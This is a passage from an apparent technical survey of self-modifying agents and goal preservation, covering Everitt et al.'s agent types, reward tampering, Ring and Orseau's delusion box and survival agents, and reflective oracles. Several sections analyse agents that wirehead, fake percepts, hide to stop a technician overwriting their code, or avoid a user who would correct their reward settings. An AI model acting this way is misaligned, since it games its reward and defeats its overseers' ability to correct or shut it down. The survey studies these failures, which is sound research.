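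In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this to acceptance rules, the tests that a proposed self-modification must pass. They ask whether an automatic rule could always return an answer, accepting every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose the present program outputs 0 and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. A candidate program can run the acceptance rule on its own code, then output 0 if the rule accepts it and 1 if the rule rejects it. The rule therefore either accepts a program that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

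Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for rules that judge one candidate at a time is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also prove that no search procedure can reliably do the easier task of returning one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Letting the acceptance rule toss coins and err up to a third of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could simulate all the coin tosses and take the majority answer.

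If policy names are programs, no algorithm can compute the exact value of every named policy. But an optimiser may not need all those values to find a best policy. In the original workshop, no action brings a part with probability above 0.8, so no policy can be worth more than "always work", and we can know this without calculating what the other programs would do.

### Properties that persist through a change

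Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can predict if a safe program will remain safe after modifying itself. The paper represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. In the paper, a program "preserves" safety if it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. Programs with the same behaviour must have successors with the same behaviour. A program that never outputs anything must be unsafe, and so must its successor. At least one safe program must have an unsafe successor. The first assumption makes preserving safety a property of a program's behaviour, and the other two ensure that some programs have this property and some lack it. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it preserves safety.

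This proof is sound, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the successor will be safe when we already know that the present program is. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and self-modification deletes its outputs for every input except 0. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right whenever the present program is safe. Whether the present program is safe remains undecidable in this example, which is Rice's original result.

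The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules of self-modification. Suppose "safe" means that the workshop program works at the first step, and the successor's first action is whatever the present program would do after "work, part". We then can't infer from the present program's safety whether its successor is safe. Predicting that would require deciding what an arbitrary program does after one particular history, and the argument behind Rice's theorem shows that no general method can do this.

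It is also too strong to conclude, as Gumbau Mezquita does, that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose the workshop machine must idle at every tenth step for maintenance. Its designers put the program inside a fixed outer loop that forces "idle" at those steps, and also outputs "idle" whenever the program takes too long to answer. The agent may rewrite everything except the loop. Its behaviour can keep changing for ever, and a short proof shows that every successor will respect the maintenance rule. Gumbau Mezquita concedes the general point when discussing "shielding", saying that the theorem may not apply if only a small, fixed set of changes is allowed, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

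### Guarantees for restricted classes of program

These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned with its intended objectives, and argues that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to check arbitrary ones afterwards.

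Designers could obtain such guarantees by restricting the system to programs that always halt and to a finite world. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only makes each fixed finite case decidable. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Even a single finite case may take too long to check. The objection rules out a universal checker for finite systems, but designers can still choose a system for which they can prove the statement they need, as with the outer loop.

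Time limits also make an exact search possible again. Moser and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find an improvement whenever one exists among a fixed number of proposals, if it runs each for a limited number of steps and counts only what happens in them. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes longer than one candidate is allowed. For agents that interact with an environment, they require a finite horizon, finitely many actions and observations, computable probabilities and rewards that are rational numbers, and a cap on computation at each step. The ten-step workshop meets these conditions if its programs have a time limit. But the guarantee covers only the score within the limits, and a program's later behaviour may be much worse.

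An agent that wants guarantees with no time limit can require a proof of improvement before each change, as the Gödel machine does. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a change that makes things worse. Moser and colleagues show that any such rule must also reject infinitely many real improvements, because a computer can list every change that has a proof but, in their setting, cannot list every real improvement. If the successor will also act on proofs, the agent faces Löb's theorem too, which limits what a proof system can establish about its own reliability.

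## When does a perfect optimiser keep its goal?

An agent could meet every requirement in the previous section, always take the action with the highest value, and still abandon its goal. This can happen because "value" has more than one plausible definition once an agent can modify itself. Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions, which differ in the utility function that scores later steps and the policy the agent assumes will choose its later actions.

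| Kind of agent | Utility function that scores a later step | Policy assumed to choose later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one then in force | Either |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The one then in force |

The two versions of the hedonistic agent fail in the same way. Everitt and colleagues define the agent using the present policy, and they note that their theorem about it also holds with the later policy.

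Reinforcement learning researchers write Q for the value of taking a particular action after a particular history, and V for the value of following a policy from then on. In this notation the three definitions are:

hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(hae) + γ × V(π_now, hae)]

ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(hae) + γ × V(π_now, hae)]

realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(hae) + γ × V(π_next, hae)]

h is the history, a is the action (including any modification), e is the percept that follows, and hae is the history with both added. The subscript "next" marks whatever the action installs. E is the average over possible percepts, weighted by the agent's belief, and γ is the discount factor. Each V applies the same rule one step later. The ignorant and realistic definitions keep u_now as the scoring function however far ahead the calculation goes, while the hedonistic definition switches to a new scoring function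 whenever the agent's plan installs one.

### One offer, three valuations

A simpler workshop machine has a utility function that gives 0.6 for every step of work and 0 for every step of idling, and its discount factor is 0.9. Working forever is therefore worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. At the first step, the machine can work and keep its utility function, or work and install one that always returns 1. A successor with the new function would have no preference between actions, and we can suppose it idles.

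A hedonistic machine scores the future with the new function, starting with the step in which it installs that function. The total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Since 10 is more than 6, the machine makes the change.

An ignorant machine scores the future with the original function and assumes its present policy, which always works, will choose every later action. It calculates a score of 6 whether or not it installs the new function, so it has no reason to prefer either option.

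A realistic machine also scores the future with the original function, but it predicts that its successor will idle. Installing the new function would bring 0.6 for the present step and nothing afterwards, compared with 6 for keeping the original, so the machine keeps the original.

| Kind of agent | Calculated value of keeping | Calculated value of installing | Real value of its choice, by the original function |
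|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 6 or 0.6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |

All three machines start with the same belief and utility function, and each correctly maximises the value it calculates.

### Why the hedonistic agent gives up its function

Everitt and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem 14. Let u′ be the utility function that returns 1 for every history, and let π′ be a policy that installs u′ at every step and always takes the same world action, which can be any action at all. Then for every policy π and every history h,

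V_hedonistic(π, h) ≤ V_hedonistic(π′, h).

Every step of π′ scores 1, so its value is 1 / (1 − γ), and no policy can have a higher value because no step can score more than 1. The policy has to install u′ again at each step because the hedonistic definition scores each step by the function the policy installs there.

The theorem shows that an optimal hedonistic agent can behave badly, though it doesn't have to. The machine could instead install "1 for having just worked" and go on working. That plan is also worth 10 by the hedonistic calculation, and it earns the full 6 by the original function. By the same hedonistic calculation, keeping the original function is worth only 6, so a hedonistic machine is certain to drop it. The definition gives it no reason to choose a replacement that keeps it working.

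In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving so that it can keep getting perfect scores, and it may be hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, which they regard as a very simple agent of this type. In a milder case, the agent doesn't care whether it is shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

The hedonistic formula doesn't contain u_now, so the function the agent holds today affects its choice only as one of the functions it could hold tomorrow. We could therefore say that the hedonistic machine's goal was always to get high scores from whatever function it held, not to work. On this description, the machine keeps its goal, but its designers gave it a different goal from the one they had in mind. The theorems don't settle which description is better, because modification independence rules out a utility function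 that scores the agent's own stored function.

The distinction matters for ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises the rewards it will actually observe. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock in the goal area adds or subtracts a point, and another does the same for diamonds. Each setting is stored on a square of the grid, and the agent flips it by standing on that square. The designers want diamonds to add points and rocks to subtract them. An optimal standard agent changes the settings so that both add points, then pushes both into the goal area.

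The remedy is to score predicted futures with the function the agent holds when it chooses. The paper credits this solution to Schmidhuber and suggests that he may have been the first to meet the problem, while designing the Gödel machine. In the grid, an agent that uses the remedy and foresees its successors' choices does not change the settings. But the starting settings wrongly reward rocks, so the agent delivers rocks and avoids the user who would correct the settings.

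### Why the ignorant agent is indifferent

Theorem 15 concerns two policies that behave identically except for one modification. After a certain history h, both take the same world action, but π installs one successor and π* installs another. If the utility function and all the policies involved respond only to world histories, then

V_ignorant(π*, h) = V_ignorant(π, h).

After that step, the two possible histories differ only in the name they record. An ignorant agent calculates value using only its belief, its utility function and its present policy. None of these depends on names, so the agent must assign both histories the same value.

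An ignorant agent is therefore never tempted to change its goal, and the danger is that it will do so by accident. How great the danger is depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose the workshop machine tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to install the function that leads to idling. Its real value is then given by

V = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, so V is about 1.1.

If it makes the harmful choice only once in a hundred steps on average, its real value is about 5.5. In both cases the machine calculates 6 as long as it keeps its original function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that damages its own circuitry because it can't see why that would matter.

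### Why the realistic agent's successors act well

Theorem 16 is the positive result. It assumes that the belief and the original utility function are modification-independent, and that the first policy π₁ has a name and is optimal by the realistic definition. Let π_t be the policy in force at step t. Then for every step t and every history h that the agent can reach by following its successive policies,

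Q_realistic(h, π_t(h)) = Q_realistic(h, π₁(h)),

where the original utility function scores both sides. In words, whatever the agent has turned into by step t, its next action is worth exactly as much by the original goal as the action the first policy would have taken.

Everitt and colleagues prove this by induction. The first action is optimal because π₁ chooses it. Now suppose the policy in force at step t also chooses an optimal action, and that this action installs a successor that would act less than optimally after some possible percept. The agent could have taken the same world action and installed π₁ instead, which would have been at least as good after every percept and strictly better after that one. Since the belief gives every percept a probability above zero, installing π₁ would have had a strictly higher expected value. The action at step t was therefore not optimal, which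 contradicts the assumption. So the successor must act optimally after every percept, and the same argument applies to its own successor.

This proof relies on modification independence, which guarantees that the best achievable value after a step depends only on the world history. The agent can therefore fairly compare a history in which it installed the successor with one in which it installed π₁.

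To see how strict the argument is, suppose a warning lamp in the workshop lights up at one step in a thousand, at random. A proposed successor works for ever unless the lamp lights during the step in which the machine installs it, in which case it idles for ever. Installing this successor is worth

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.999 × 6 = 5.9946,

compared with 6 for keeping the original policy. A perfect optimiser rejects the successor over a difference of 0.0054. An agent that tolerates errors of that size might accept it, and such errors can grow as the agent goes on modifying itself.

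Tětek and colleagues later found a shorter proof. If the policy in force at step t is expected to lose δ compared with the best possible behaviour, then the first policy's value at step 1 includes that loss, discounted to γ^(t−1) × δ. The first policy is optimal and so loses nothing, so δ must be zero.

They also say that the theorem should be slightly weaker, with the equality holding only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They report that counterexamples to the original wording are easy to find. The correction seems to matter less than it sounds, because both papers define beliefs so that every percept always has a probability above zero. With finitely many possible percepts, every history the agent can reach by a given step then has a positive probability too, so an equality that holds almost surely holds on all of them. A counterexample needs a belief that rules some percept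 out. If the workshop machine is certain that the lamp can never light, it calculates that it loses nothing by installing a successor that would break down if the lamp did light. Real agents might well hold such beliefs, and the theorem does not protect them if those beliefs are wrong.

### Which changes the theorem allows

Theorem 16 covers only the histories that the agent actually reaches. Everitt and colleagues note that a later policy may act badly on other histories, but that this should never affect what the agent does.

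Suppose the workshop machine considers a successor that works unless its latest action was to idle, in which case it idles for ever. A machine that has always worked will never face that case, so the successor is worth 6 and the theorem allows the change. The original machine, however, would have gone back to work after an idle step, because an optimal policy in this model must choose well after every history, including histories that its own choices would never produce. If a power cut outside the model forced both machines to idle once, only the original would recover. A perfect optimiser can therefore become less robust through self-modification without losing any value that it can calculate.

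The theorem also allows changes that make no difference to value. The agent may install faster code that gives the same actions, or a policy that chooses differently between equally good actions. It may even replace its utility function, provided that every policy that is optimal for the new function is also optimal for the old one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states this condition in a footnote about realistic agents, under their later name, "TI-considering". In the workshop, the function "1 for having just worked" meets the condition because only a policy that always works is optimal for it. The function that always returns 1 does not, because idling is also optimal for it. If the machine somehow knew that its successor would break ties in favour of working, even that function would be worth 6, and a realistic machine could install it without loss.

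Theorem 16 guarantees goal preservation in the sense that the agent's behaviour remains good by its original utility function, but it leaves open whether the stored function stays the same. Everitt and colleagues conclude at one point that a realistic agent "will not self-modify", which is more than they prove. They put it more carefully when they say that all optimal policies are "essentially" non-modifying.

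Some changes that are harmless by the original function may still be unwelcome to the designers. Many learning agents occasionally take a random action, in case they learn something they had missed. If the workshop machine idles at random on a tenth of its steps, it expects 5.4 instead of 6. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Theorem 16 does not apply to the exploring policy, which was never optimal, but removing the exploration clearly scores higher in the realistic calculation.

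### Hibbard's earlier result

Bill Hibbard had already proved a similar proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His paper is mainly about agents that tamper with their own observations, and proposes a type of utility function that gives them no reason to do so. He then asks whether an agent with this utility function might modify it and start deceiving itself.

In Hibbard's model, each policy gives an action and the next policy. The best policy, π*, chooses whichever pair has the highest value after each history:

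π*(h) = the pair (a, π) that maximises v(π, ha).

Here v(π, ha) is the expected value, over possible observations, of continuing with policy π after the agent takes action a. The agent uses one utility function to score everything, and the later policy chooses the later actions, so this is a realistic agent in the sense used above.

By Proposition 4, for every history h there is an action a such that π*(h) = (a, π*), so the best policy always chooses itself as its successor. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better than π* after some history, it would also have to be strictly better after at least one of the possible next observations. But by definition π* makes the best available choice of action and policy after that observation, so no other policy can be strictly better there.

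Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the program for π*, and that π* changes policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain, and notes that the Gödel machine follows the same rule.

The first assumption is needed because an agent whose weights for future rewards change with age can gain by replacing its own decision rule. π* chooses afresh after every history, so with such weights it could depart from its own earlier plans. In Lattimore and Hutter's example from the previous section, the patient path is worth 9 to the agent at step 1, but the agent settles for 8 because it knows it will abandon that path at step 2. If it could modify itself, it would install a successor that stays on the patient path and gets the 9.

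Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its beliefs under the proposition. In his account, the agent cannot use predictions to assess a new predictive model, because those predictions would come from the old model. It instead learns the new model from its history, and the framework already includes this type of learning.

Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard's third assumption hides a weakness in his result. He shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but an agent may have many optimal policies, and his proposition does not show that the others are safe. For safety, they argue, it is better to prove that things cannot go wrong than that they can go right. Their Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. They also prove separately that an optimal policy exists, which Hibbard assumes.

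They also point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent calculates 6 whether it keeps or changes its function. If it changes only for a strict improvement, it keeps the function forever and does earn 6. Because the statement holds equally for ignorant and realistic agents, designers cannot use it to choose which to build.

Such a rule would give an ignorant agent little protection in practice, because it prevents harmful changes only when there is a tie. Suppose the machine has a fast mode that earns 0.7 at a step instead of 0.6, but burns out its controller on first use, so that it can only idle afterwards. The ignorant machine assumes that it will keep working in fast mode for ever, so it calculates a value of 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7, which is more than 6. It switches and ends up with 0.7. A realistic machine compares 0.7 with 6 and does not switch. Everitt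 and colleagues' formal model excludes this case, because there the agent could use the fast mode while keeping its policy.

### Is the result built into the definition?

One could object that Theorem 16 proves very little. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the realistic value function, so an agent that maximises this function will do well by that measure. They call this part of their result "nearly tautological".

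The objection is largely right. The theorem goes slightly further than the definition because it applies to the policy in force at each reachable step, as well as to the total calculated at the start. The proof by Tětek and colleagues shows why this adds little. If the first calculation already counts every possible later loss, an agent with no overall loss cannot have a loss at any reachable step.

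The theorem's contribution is mostly useful to designers. It shows that they don't need a utility function that punishes self-modification and don't have to control how the agent chooses between equally good successors. Neither point is obvious from the definition of a realistic agent, and Hibbard's proposition did not establish the second.

The two negative theorems seem more informative than the positive one. The hedonistic and ignorant agents are perfect optimisers of precisely defined quantities, yet both can lose the goal completely. As Everitt and colleagues conclude, Omohundro's argument needs both premises described earlier: the agent must judge the future by its present utility function, and it must predict its successors' choices.

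Summaries of the result sometimes conflate the two. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, gives scoring by the present function as the exact condition for self-modification to be harmless. An ignorant agent also meets that condition but can still damage itself, as the paper later acknowledges. "Harmless" also has to mean guaranteed to be harmless, because a hedonistic agent may happen to choose a good replacement function and an ignorant one may happen never to modify itself.

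Greater intelligence would not supply the missing condition. A hedonistic agent that becomes better at finding ways to modify itself will take less time to find the function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent gains nothing from an accurate model of its own code if it still plans with the ignorant measure.

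## What changes when the agent's code is part of the world?

Theorem 16 covers agents whose policy changes only when they choose to change it. A real machine stores its policy in physical memory, where people and other programs may read or overwrite it, and it might learn to tamper with the wires that carry its percepts. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined both possibilities for agents modelled on AIXI. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems, although some of the arguments amount to short proofs.

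### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its percepts before they reach it. In the model, one part of each action goes to the outside world and another part is a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent perceives only the result. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged.

Suppose the original workshop machine, whose utility function gives 1 for each finished part it perceives, has a delusion box that it can program to show a finished part at every step. This raises its value from 8 to 10, even if it never works again. A realistic agent will do this, and can do so without altering its utility function. Goal preservation still holds in the sense of Theorem 16, because the machine scores as well as possible by its original function. The problem is that the function scores what the machine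 perceives, not what is on the bench. Ring and Orseau point out that being a Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using the box.

They compare four agents that differ in what they score.

| Agent | What it scores | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward that arrives as part of each percept | Yes, to show the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake the achievement |
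| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next percept | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it has ruled out | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and r the average reward it expects per step if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show full reward is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

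P > 1 / (2 − r).

If it expects 0.8 per step, the threshold is about 0.83.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, written here as P. The value of its goal halves with every step of delay. If achieving the real goal takes six steps and the box can display the right percepts in three, achieving the goal is worth at most 1/64, and faking it with the box is worth at least P/8. The agent therefore fakes the goal if P exceeds 1/8.

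A good predictor that initially gives the true environment a probability of one in a million makes about 20 mistakes before it learns to predict that environment. The environments with a delusion box have a higher combined probability than the true one alone, so the prediction-seeking agent makes fewer mistakes learning that it has a box than learning how its world works. It then programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as the same percept for ever.

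The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from such percepts, because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from what it has programmed the box to show. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence. That seems too hopeful as a general remedy. The design resists the box because its utility function favours no particular percept, and designers who want finished parts can't give their agent such a function.

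Other researchers have looked for remedies that leave the designers more choice of goal. Everitt and colleagues let the utility function depend on the agent's actions as well as its percepts, which can prevent some self-delusion. The workshop function could then give 0 at any step where the machine has programmed the box to change its percepts, though the designers would have to know which actions do that. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value, to stop them from corrupting the source of their rewards.

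### Survival agents

In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes for its next step, and each percept includes the code the agent actually gets. A separate, infinitely fast computer still runs the code. The agent calculates value using the realistic definition.

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. This utility function violates modification independence because it depends on the agent's own code. They argue that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves identically to the survival agent.

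The main condition is that the agent's code can only be replaced by a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The intact agent always sets the box to show 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, so maximising reward and preserving the code are the same task. The agent can still see danger because it can leave the rest of each percept unaltered.

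Suppose the box shows the machine a reward of 1 at every step. On the workshop floor, a technician has a 1% chance per step of replacing the machine's code with the simpleton's. The machine can avoid this risk entirely by hiding in a locked cupboard. With the usual discount factor of 0.9, staying on the floor is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2, and hiding is worth 10. The machine therefore hides, regardless of how many parts it could make.

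The result depends heavily on what the simpleton's code does. If that code also set the box to show 1, the agent would lose no reward when the technician overwrote it, and it would have no reason to hide. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box protects its code only as far as doing so protects its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau's argument also covers only the optimal agent, which already knows its environment. They consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave similarly.

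The goal of surviving can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they must replace their real percepts to fake what they score, and without those percepts they can't see threats to their code. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its real goal, if that is not too dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but it needs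 more than survival because it would learn nothing in a dull place.

The environment may also alter what the agent remembers. A companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), shows that in some such environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose a machine has two steps in which to press two different buttons, and somebody wipes its memory in between. A machine with a deterministic policy presses the same button twice and always fails, while one that tosses a coin at each step succeeds half the time.

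### Choosing the first program

These agents still depend on an outside computer to run their code. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes that computer, so the environment both stores and runs the agent.

An intermediate version of their model, in which the environment stores the agent's code but does not run it, already rules out an agent that does well in every environment. For any reinforcement-learning agent, some environment gives that agent's code a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent 1. This could not happen in the ordinary model, because two agents that act alike always get the same percepts.

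In the final version there are no separate actions or percepts, only successive states of the agent, written π₁, π₂ and so on. The value of a sequence of states is

V(π₁…π_t) = Σ ρ(π_t+1 | π₁…π_t) × [γ_t+1 × u(π₁…π_t+1) + V(π₁…π_t+1)].

The sum runs over all possible next states. ρ gives the probability of each one, u is the utility function, and γ is the weight given to that step. The best agent is the first program π₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length.

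Limiting the length of the first program ensures that a best one exists, because only finitely many programs are short enough. Without the limit, the best first program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the first program, which may grow once it is running. The model needs no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

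The optimisation over policies therefore happens once, outside the agent and before it starts. Everything the agent does later follows from running its first program in its environment. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define that program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

The agent doesn't need to contain its utility function. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and the utility function gives 1 for as long as that pattern survives somewhere on the grid. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart is likely to last longest, and if the square is large enough, it may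 have to detect and avoid gliders in sophisticated ways. But no part of it has to represent the goal of keeping the heart intact. After a few steps, it may also be impossible to say where the agent ends and the rest of the grid begins. It is then unclear what it would mean for the agent's stored utility function to have changed, though the original function can still score what happens.

Orseau and Ring do not prove that the agent's successors will serve the original goal. By definition, no first program has a higher expected score than the best one, where the score includes everything that follows from running the program. But even the best score may be low. The proof of Theorem 16 relies on comparing each proposed successor with keeping the original policy, but the agent may be unable to keep it in an environment that overwrites code, as with the workshop machine that wears out after one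 step of work.

The forum post *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* describes a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, with a computer built inside a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The computer holds a description of its world, including itself, which it obtains by quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own source code. It looks for a proof that sending a certain output to guns that fire gliders will achieve its goal, then sends that output. If the goal is an empty universe, the computer destroys itself. If the goal is to move an unknown pattern 100 cells to the right, it will presumably build something with sensors, since it has none of its own.

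The post's author argues that such a computer needs no built-in drive to protect its goal, because it evaluates every output, including any successor it builds, by the resulting state of the world. The author concludes that stable values may depend more on an accurate self-model than on a deep theory of goals. A commenter replied that this assumes nothing disturbs the first calculation, and that a computer which finds merely good successors may drift from its goal over many generations. The author accepted both points. The conclusion seems sound with known physics and proofs, but that is close to assuming a perfect optimiser again.

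### A model that contains its own modeller

Orseau and Ring avoid self-reference by calculating each program's value from outside the agent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that a self-improving agent could use the same framework to choose its next version. It would then treat its later versions as an ordinary part of the environment and would have to convince itself that they will behave well. Because the agent would be doing the calculation itself, it would have to reason about its own reasoning.

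One difficulty is that an agent inside the world it is trying to model is smaller than that world, so it may be unable to store even one completely accurate hypothesis about it. *Embedded Agency*, an exposition by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts this agent with a player who can hold every possible video game in his head. Quining lets the agent include its own code in the model, but it may still have no quicker way to find out what the code will do than to run it.

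Contradiction is a separate problem that more computing power does not remove. Suppose the workshop machine has a perfect predictor of its own next action, and its code makes it do the opposite of the prediction. Then neither "work" nor "idle" can be a correct prediction.

Even an agent that doesn't behave so perversely has trouble if it knows its own action in advance. To calculate the expected utility of idling, it may use the probability of each outcome given that it idles. If it is certain that it will work instead, this calculation divides by the probability of idling, which is zero.

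### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle resolves the contradiction by answering some questions at random. It is a hypothetical device that any program may consult, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define it through questions of the form: does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p? T may itself consult the oracle. The rules are:

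- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
- In any other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Suppose the perverse machine asks the oracle whether its probability of working is greater than one half, then idles if the answer is yes and works if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the machine works with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, the machine would work more than half the time, and the oracle would always have to answer yes, so q would be 1. If q were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, so q would be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the machine then works with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random in that case.

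Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had proved that one oracle can answer every such question consistently. Leike and colleagues construct one by listing all possible questions and building a series of approximate answer tables. The table at stage k covers the first k questions, with answers rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), and running the relevant programs for k steps is enough to check it. Each table refines the one before, and the series converges to a reflective oracle. A computer can therefore approximate the oracle arbitrarily closely, but it cannot compute how long it must run to reach a given accuracy. Because the oracle can sometimes answer at random, it doesn't provide enough information to solve Turing's halting problem.

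With these oracles, an agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself, which AIXI's cannot. Leike and colleagues construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the optimal policies for an agent with beliefs about that class. An agent in the class can therefore assign some probability to the actual policy of another agent that is reasoning about it.

An agent isn't guaranteed to do well just because the truth is among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues point out that it may still explore too little in an unknown world where one mistake can cause permanent damage. Their main results are about whether agents learn to predict one another and settle into stable strategies. They do not show that an agent's goal survives a change to its code.

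### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans its future actions and never has to predict them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with prediction. Self-AIXI holds one belief about its environment and another about which policy it is following, and it updates the belief about its policy as it observes its own actions. At each step it chooses the best immediate action, assuming that its later actions will follow its current belief about its policy.

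Suppose the workshop machine assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that it always works, which is worth 8, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it always idles, which is worth 1. Its expected value from the next step on is 4.5. Working now is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.85, and idling now is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.15. The machine therefore works, which rules out the hypothesis that it always idles. From then on, it correctly predicts that it will always work.

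Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. They assume that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own, and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly limits how far its value may fall short of optimal after actions it would not normally take. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two others. Neither the theorem nor the experiments deal with self-modification or goal preservation.

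In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the paper gives no example of a class that satisfies the first assumption, and that the second nearly assumes the conclusion. He illustrates the second objection with an agent that wants to swim to another island. Once it jumps into the water, it can either swim or let itself sink. Say that staying put is worth 5, crossing 8 and drowning 0. If the agent believes it is only 50% likely to swim after jumping, it values jumping at 4 and stays put. It would have swum, because swimming is clearly better once it is in the water, but it never jumps and so never finds this out.

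Reflective oracles can meet the first assumption. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use them to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. This settles a question Catt and colleagues left open. The result concerns self-knowledge, and an agent may predict itself correctly even if its successors don't serve the same goal.

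In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have agents form beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. An agent's actions can then be evidence about the rest of the world. For example, two copies of an agent may each have to choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each would gain by defecting alone. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's may cooperate. The framework favours universes that take less code to describe, and two similar agents take less code than two unrelated ones. An agent's successors are often similar to it, so the same reasoning might apply to them. But the paper's announced results concern prediction and cooperation, not whether goals survive self-modification.

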